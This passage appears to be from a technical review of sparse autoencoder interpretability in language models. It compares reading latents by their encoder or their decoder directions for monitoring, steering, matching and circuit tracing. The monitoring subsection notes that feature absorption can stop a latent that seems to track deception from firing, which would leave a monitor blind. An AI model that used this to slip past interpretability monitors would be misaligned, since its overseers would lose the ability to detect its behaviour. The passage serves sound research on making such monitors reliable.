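In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both.

One layer 8 latent fires on "primary" and has "primary" and its variants at the top of its decoder projection. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When steered strongly with this latent, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than writing "primary" itself. A layer 22 latent with "hair" at the top of its decoder projection has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

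The "primary" latent also changes how we should read Gemma's U-shaped pattern. The decoder projection is supposed to show which tokens a latent promotes, but in Gemma's early layers it often lists the tokens that activate the latent. This is possible because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. So a coherent decoder projection doesn't by itself show that a latent promotes the tokens listed.

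Liu and Deng's ablations don't necessarily contradict this. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, where latents have output scores near zero, ablating a coherent latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 1.4. But raising a logit by 1.4 multiplies a small probability by only about 4, so a token with a probability of one in a million remains extremely unlikely. Liu and Deng also measured the absolute change, so their figure includes cases where the latent was lowering its top token's logit. For example, the model may well have learned not to write "primary" twice in a row.

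Filtering out latents with low output scores improved steering. Without a filter, generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Keeping only latents from late layers gave an average of about 0.8, so the output score provides information that the layer doesn't. However, some improvement was to be expected because the output score and this measure of success use the same token list.

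AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether the steered text contains the target concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table shows results for instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
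| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoReFT, which trains on examples of the concept | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published AxBench results. Compared with their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts of the discarded latents, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the others.

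Choosing several latents at once doesn't solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents on three tasks and steered with the top *k*. Steering didn't improve consistently as *k* grew with any of the rankings, probably because some highly ranked latents have little effect or push the model the wrong way.

### An audit of latents with matching decoder directions

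Researchers often say that an SAE has found a feature if one of its decoder directions closely matches the feature's direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether the matching latent also fires when the feature is present. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the activations of a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The toy model represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal examined two of the SAEs, one with 4 active latents per input and one with 13.

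For each of the 22 features, Bal chose the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. He then presented the feature alone, ablated the latent, and divided the drop in the model's output for that feature by the average change in its outputs for the other features. This ratio is the ablation specificity.

The median specificity was 169 for the SAE with 4 active latents and zero for the one with 13. Across both SAEs, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the specificity was 0.657. Latents with a better decoder match therefore tended to have more specific effects, but the cosine accounted for less than half of the variance in log specificity.

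The zeros came from latents that never fired. In the SAE with 13 active latents, this was the case for 17 of the 22 features, or 77%. The paper's abstract presents that figure as a share of features that pass the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, but according to the main text, only one of the 17 met that standard.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, and the numbers changed considerably.

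| After retraining | 4 active latents | 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a matching latent | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matching latents that never fired for the feature | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation between cosine and specificity, where the latent fired | 0.859 | 0.471 |

The five latents that never fired when their matched features were present have decoder directions nearly opposite to those features, with cosines between −0.986 and −0.9998. They are therefore not strong evidence that a decoder direction can be right while the encoder is wrong. The toy model had placed some pairs of features in opposite directions, and Bal ignored the sign when matching, so one latent was the closest match for both features in a pair. For example, latent 78 fires every time feature 1 is present and never when feature 8 is, and the directions of these two features have a cosine of −0.9998.

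These cases are therefore not evidence of a gap between encoder and decoder. Latent 78 could have parallel directions and still behave this way, because a TopK latent with a ReLU fires only for positive readings. Since its firing strength can't be negative, it also can't help reconstruct feature 8. Other latents must do that, and one of them may match feature 8 almost as well with the correct sign. Matching by signed cosine would show whether such a latent exists.

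Bal also forced these latents to negative values, which no input could produce, and this strongly raised the output for the missing feature. He concludes that a feature can be invisible to monitoring but steerable through the same latent. This is true of the decoder axis, but a researcher who steers this way is adding −*d*, the opposite direction to what the latent adds when it fires.

A gap between the two directions might cause a latent with the correct sign to almost never fire, but this problem is rarer in these data. The feature with a cosine of 0.92 in the first run may be an example. Another possible example, with a cosine of 0.924, appeared only when Bal ran the same code on Windows, where tiny rounding differences changed which latents were among the top 13. Competition from other latents could explain both without any tilt in the encoder.

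On a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from 8 positive and 8 negative prompts each. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose decoder direction matched the concept direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never fired on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in language models.

### Different readings from parallel directions

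Even if a latent's encoder and decoder directions were identical, what activates it could differ from what it changes. Let *h*(*t*) be the activation that the earlier layers produce for token *t* in some context, and let the matrix *J* describe how the final activation responds to a small change at the SAE's layer. Leaving out the bias, the latent's reading is

e · h(t)

and ablating it at strength *f* changes the logit of token *t* by approximately

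−f Uₜ · (Jd)

These expressions still depend on *h* and *J* when *e* equals *d*. The token projections avoid both by assuming that the other layers don't change the information.

The "primary" latent might work as in this toy model, which has two-dimensional activations. The first coordinate of the final activation is the logit for "primary", and the second is the logit for "school". At the SAE's layer, the word "primary" produces the activation (1, 0), and a tied latent with direction (1, 0) fires at strength 1. A later layer then adds twice the first coordinate to the second, so the final activation is (1, 2) and the model predicts "school".

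Ablating the latent lowers the logit for "school" by 2 and the logit for "primary" by 1. The latent fires on "primary" but mainly promotes "school", even though its encoder-decoder cosine is 1. This difference arises because the model uses the current word to predict the next one, not because of a flaw in the SAE.

Conversely, both readings of a latent can identify the same feature even though its encoder and decoder directions differ. This is true of every latent in the toy SAE from the first section when its biases and thresholds are removed.

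Gemma-2-9B's latents match their input tokens in the first half of the model and promote output tokens in the last third. The average cosine between their encoder and decoder directions changes little after the early layers, so a gradual shift from processing the input to predicting the output explains the change better than a growing mismatch between the two directions does.

Neither Gur-Arieh and colleagues nor Arad and colleagues compare the disagreement between a latent's two readings with its encoder-decoder cosine, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the weights. One could test this by replacing a latent's encoder direction with its decoder direction, refitting the bias and threshold, and collecting the top-activating texts again. The "primary" latent would probably still fire on "primary", because later layers cause the difference between its two readings.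 Latent 6510, which doesn't fire on "short" even though the word starts with S, might start to fire on it.

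## The case for reading a latent by its encoder, its decoder or both

The "primary" latent fires on one word and promotes another, while latent 6510 writes "starts with S" but does not fire on "short". For each latent, a description of when it fires differs from a description of what it writes, and both are correct. Researchers usually want one label per latent, though. Some take the label from the decoder direction and some from the firing pattern, while others insist on keeping both descriptions.

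### The decoder direction as an estimate of the feature

Papers that identify a latent with a single vector usually choose its decoder direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, for example, equates each SAE feature with a row of the decoder matrix. Nanda chose the decoder direction because interference tilts the encoder direction away from the feature. When Bussmann and Leask compared latents across SAEs in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, they adopted Nanda's reason and gave another, that the decoder direction determines what the latent changes in later layers.

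*Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes the same choice for a different reason. It calls the encoder discriminative, because it tells inputs apart, and the decoder generative, because it produces the reconstruction. It considers the generative part the more natural representation of what the SAE has learned.

The argument about later layers is true by construction, since an active latent affects them only through what it writes. The argument from interference is weaker. It gives a reason to distrust the encoder direction, but the decoder direction estimates a feature well only if the latent fires on the right inputs and writes a single feature. The second condition fails when a child latent has absorbed its parent, because it then writes both features.

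Someone who prefers the decoder could reply that we can split a mixed direction into parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on a model's activations. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of 49,152 decoder directions from an average of four of its 2,304 latents. It split the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included one for words starting with R.

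Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The first-letter parts also fit Chanin and colleagues' finding that a latent specific to the word "short" wrote first-letter information. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The descriptions of the parts also came from texts that activate the original latents, so this way of reading decoder directions still relies on firing patterns.

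### The firing pattern as the meaning

The case for interpreting a latent by its input side depends more on when the latent fires than on the encoder direction itself. A description such as "words that start with S" predicts which new texts will activate the latent, and anyone can check that prediction without knowing what the later layers do.

Bussmann and Leask also relied on firing patterns, although they matched latents by their decoder directions. They built hybrid SAEs by collecting latents from SAEs of several sizes, keeping their encoder directions and retraining the decoder. They expected these latents to stay interpretable partly because the latents would fire on exactly the same inputs as before. One latent's retrained decoder direction still promoted largely the same tokens, but its cosine with the original was only 0.73. Bussmann and Leask counted a latent as new if its best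 decoder match was 0.7 or lower, so this one was close to counting as new.

*Steering LLMs?* also draws on both readings. It treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe is a detector, so its closest counterpart in an SAE latent is the encoder direction. Yet the paper uses the decoder directions as its features.

A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* raised the main objection to relying on firing patterns. An untied encoder suppresses a latent on inputs that other latents can account for better, so we can understand its strongest activations only in the context of all the other latents. For example, the word "short" alone doesn't explain why latent 6510 misses it, and we also have to find latent 1085. The words a latent misses also depend on the SAE. When two SAEs were compared, the latent for female words missed "Lily" only in the wider one.

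In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng object for a different reason. They consider descriptions based on activating texts correlational, because such descriptions don't specify what suppressing the latent would change in the model's computation.

### The pair as the unit

Liu and Deng treat a latent as a pair of vectors: an encoder vector that reads from the activation and a decoder vector that writes to it. Because these are different operations, either vector may be interpretable when the other is not. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* also defines a latent as an encoder-decoder pair, even though the paper matches latents by their decoder directions alone.

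Keeping both vectors avoids losing information, but we still have to decide what to conclude when they disagree. The commenter on the absorption post suggested comparing the top activations along each direction, treating the encoder's list as the latent's "specific" meaning and the decoder's as its "broad" meaning. The broad list would not depend on which other latents the SAE had learned, but the commenter expected it to be less clean, particularly among weaker activations.

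We can try this on the proof of absorption, assuming that the parent and child are equally strong, absorption is complete and the decoder vectors have length 1. The table gives the dot product of each input with each direction.

| Input | Parent's encoder | Parent's decoder | Child's encoder | Child's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word, *u* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| "short", *u* + *v* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

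The broad meaning is right for the parent latent, because its decoder direction responds equally to both kinds of input. For the child, the specific meaning is right, and the broad one mixes in every other S word. The encoder and decoder directions differ in both latents, but which direction to trust depends on which latent is the parent.

Latent 1085 shows why weaker activations are a problem. If the word-specific part of "short" is 4.9 times as strong as the first-letter part, the child's decoder direction gives a reading of 5.0 on "short" and 0.2 on other S words. Those other words would appear far down the broad list, among inputs that score 0.2 for unrelated reasons.

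The post's author replied that the comparison might help when training a new SAE with tied weights isn't an option. But absorption would still leave several features mixed in the decoder direction, and the encoder direction would contain the correct feature and the negatives of the excluded ones. The author nevertheless thought it worth asking whether we could find absorption in a trained SAE and then remove or reduce it.

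### Do latents with similar decoder directions fire on the same inputs?

If decoder directions and firing patterns always agreed, it would hardly matter which one we used. The best evidence of agreement is the earlier comparison of two GPT-2 SAEs, in which decoder cosines above 0.5 explained 87% of the variance in activation similarity, a correlation of about 0.93. Activation similarity is the cosine between two latents' firing strengths over many inputs:

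ρ = E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

where E is the average over inputs. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their firing strengths are always proportional.

The correlation is consistent with the proof by Suvorikova and colleagues that the two similarities can vary independently, because the proof shows what is possible and the correlation was measured in trained autoencoders. The proof's examples would also be hard to reach through training, or are ones that training would push the model away from.

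In the first example, every activation is a multiple *z* of one direction *g*. One latent fires at strength *z* when *z* is at most 2, another fires at strength *z* when *z* is above 2, and both write *g*. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. But a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder cannot implement the first latent, because the latent's pre-activation has to rise with *z* and so the latent can't switch off once *z* passes 2.

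The second example has activations *z*(*g*₁ + *g*₂), where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are perpendicular. Two latents always fire together at strength *z*, one writing *g*₁ and the other *g*₂, so their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. A sparsity penalty discourages using two latents this way, because a single latent that wrote both directions would lower the L1 total from 2*z* to 1.41*z* and the number of active latents from two to one. A cosine of 0 is also outside the range of the GPT-2 correlation.

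The correlation has a more important limit, which is that it says little about absorption. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption, which compares an SAE that has absorbed a general feature with one that hasn't, the two general latents have the same decoder direction. Their activation similarity is

ρ = √(1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the general latent's total squared firing strength that the absorbing latent has taken over. If φ is 0.2, the activation similarity is still 0.89. A latent can therefore miss a fifth of its feature by this measure and look like a close match on both measures.

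Two SAEs can also have the same exceptions. If both have a "starts with S" latent that misses "short", those latents will agree in decoder direction and in firing, even though both fail to fire on some inputs where the feature is present. The GPT-2 result supports using decoder directions to predict which latents fire alike, at least for two SAEs trained in the same way on one layer of one model, but not to predict every input on which a latent fires.

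### Which vectors each use depends on

In practice, the choice of encoder, decoder or both often depends on the calculation. In the table, latents *i* and *k* come from different SAEs trained on the same layer, and latent *j* comes from an SAE on a later layer.

| Use | Calculation | Directions involved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) | Encoder |
| Steering | x + s dᵢ | Decoder |
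| Matching by direction | dᵢ · dₖ | Both decoders |
| Matching by firing | Activation similarity of fᵢ and fₖ | Both encoders |
| Direct link in a circuit | dᵢ · eⱼ | Decoder of *i*, encoder of *j* |

#### Monitoring

If a monitor raises an alarm when a chosen latent fires, replacing that latent's decoder direction with any other vector after training would not change the alarms.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which audits SAE latents in multiple-choice question answering, treats the decoder direction as the feature and the firing strength as a measure of how active the feature is. This common and convenient convention assumes that the latent fires whenever its decoder direction is present, but absorption breaks that assumption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a latent that seems to track deception. If we relied on it, we would have no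 labels to show us when it fails to fire. A commenter on the post considered absorption dangerous mainly when we don't know about it, because we might think a feature is inactive while a different latent is representing it.

We could instead monitor the activation's dot product with the decoder direction. This would catch "short", where the parent latent does not activate, but it would also bring back the interference that the encoder was trained to remove. The decoder direction may therefore be the better monitor for a parent feature if missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. If we have labeled examples, we can train a probe instead of choosing between the encoder and decoder.

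#### Steering

Steering uses only the decoder direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), for instance, scales the decoder direction to length 1, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds the result at every token position in the prompt and the generated text.

The toy SAE from the first section shows why the encoder direction would be a poor substitute for the decoder direction. Adding latent 1's decoder direction, (1, 0), to an activation raises latent 1's pre-activation by 1 and leaves latent 2's unchanged. Adding its encoder direction, (1, −0.75), raises latent 1's pre-activation by 1.56 but lowers latent 2's by 0.94, so we would suppress a neighbouring feature as well as promote the one we wanted.

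The overlap between decoder directions also affects how far we move the activation when we steer with several latents at once. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* adds their unit decoder vectors and applies one coefficient to the sum. For a set of latents in a Qwen model, the sum had a length of 1.91, so a coefficient of −500 moved the activation by about 955, nearly as far as −1,000 would with a single latent. Comparing single and joint steering at the same coefficient would therefore be misleading.

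The encoder matters earlier, when researchers choose a latent by its label. A label that describes the texts that activate a latent may not describe what steering with it will do, which is why Arad and colleagues got better results by testing effects first. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that latents vary widely in how useful they are for steering and that the connection between interpretability and usefulness remains unclear.

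#### Matching latents across SAEs

Bricken and colleagues matched latents by how similarly they fired. Bussmann and Leask switched to decoder directions, partly because comparing them takes much less compute. Decoder directions also suited their purpose, which was to find which latents of a 1,536-latent SAE would improve the reconstruction of a 768-latent SAE if added one at a time. Adding the latent reduced the error for 628 of the 657 latents whose highest decoder cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was 0.7 or lower, but for only 281 of the 879 with a closer match. Their later paper used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the same cosine similarity doesn't mean the same thing in every SAE.

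For other purposes, neither comparison is sufficient. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption, the two general latents match perfectly by decoder but not by firing, and the two specific latents match perfectly by firing but not by decoder. If the general feature is *r* times as strong as the specific one, the decoder cosine between the specific latents is

1/√(1 + r²)

At equal strengths this cosine is 0.71, just above the GPT-2 threshold. The absorbing latent also has a cosine of 0.71 with the other SAE's general latent, so its counterpart can't be identified from decoder directions alone.

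Activation similarity also depends on the texts used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a very small language model and compared their latents by firing pattern. The measured disagreement between the same SAEs was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. Decoder cosines don't depend on the text, so they are more stable but can't reveal differences between contexts.

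If we want to match latents by their effects on the model's output, we need both halves. Suppose the later layers respond linearly, so that a matrix *J* converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. The similarity between the effects of ablating two latents is then

ρ · cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Two latents that never fire together have a similarity of zero by this measure, even if their decoder directions are identical. The matrix can also change the angle between decoder directions. In one of Suvorikova and colleagues' examples, two decoder directions share a large component and differ in the sign of a small one. If the small component makes up 1% of each direction's squared length, the cosine between the directions is 0.98. But if the shared component has no effect on the later layers, the two latents have opposite effects. Latent 1085 is close to this extreme case, since a component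 with 1.4% of the squared length caused nearly all of the effect on the spelling answer.

#### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing asks how latents in one layer affect latents in a later one. Whatever latent *i* writes stays in the residual stream, so it is still part of the activation when a later SAE reads it. If *x* is the activation at the earlier SAE, the activation at the later SAE is *x* plus the outputs of the layers between. Replacing *x* with its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error gives the later latent's pre-activation as

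zⱼ = f₁(d₁ · eⱼ) + f₂(d₂ · eⱼ) + … + other terms

The other terms are the later latent's bias and its readings of the earlier SAE's constant offset, the reconstruction error and the outputs of the layers between. The strength of the direct link from latent *i* to latent *j* is therefore

wᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ

and its contribution on a particular input is *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. Latent *i*'s encoder direction affects only how strongly it fires, and latent *j*'s decoder direction has no effect on the link at all.

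Suppose the SAEs at both layers are copies of the toy SAE. The link from each latent to its own copy is 1, and the link to the other latent's copy is 0. If we instead used the decoder directions at both layers, dᵢ · dⱼ, we would find a link of 0.6 between latents 1 and 2. Using the encoder directions at both layers would give −0.94. Neither link exists, because ablating one latent at the earlier layer would have no direct effect on the other's pre-activation at the later layer.

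A correct link can still mislead if the later SAE has absorption. Suppose the earlier SAE represents "starts with S" and "short" correctly, with decoder directions *u* and *v*, and the later SAE has a parent latent for "starts with S" with encoder direction *u* − *v*. The link from "short" to the later parent is then −1. A circuit diagram would show "short" inhibiting "starts with S", but the inhibition comes from the later SAE's encoder, not the language model. Ablating the earlier "short" latent would make the later parent fire more, but would not change the first-letter component that passes directly between the layers.

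If the absorption is in the earlier SAE instead, its "short" latent writes *u* + *v*, and its link to a correct "starts with S" latent in the later SAE is +1. The link then reveals the first-letter information that a description based on when the latent fires would leave out.

Direct links also omit everything that the layers between do with latent *i*'s contribution. Attention, for example, can depend on two latents at once. The part of an attention head's score that comes from latent *i* at the position asking for information and latent *k*, from the same SAE, at the position supplying it is

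fᵢfₖ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dₖ) / √h

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are the head's query and key matrices and *h* is the length of its query vectors. Liu and Deng derive this formula by ignoring the normalization that the model applies before attention. Apart from the firing strengths, it contains only decoder directions, because the head reads the activation through its own matrices instead of through an SAE's encoder. The encoder direction returns once the head has moved information to a new position and a later latent reads it there.
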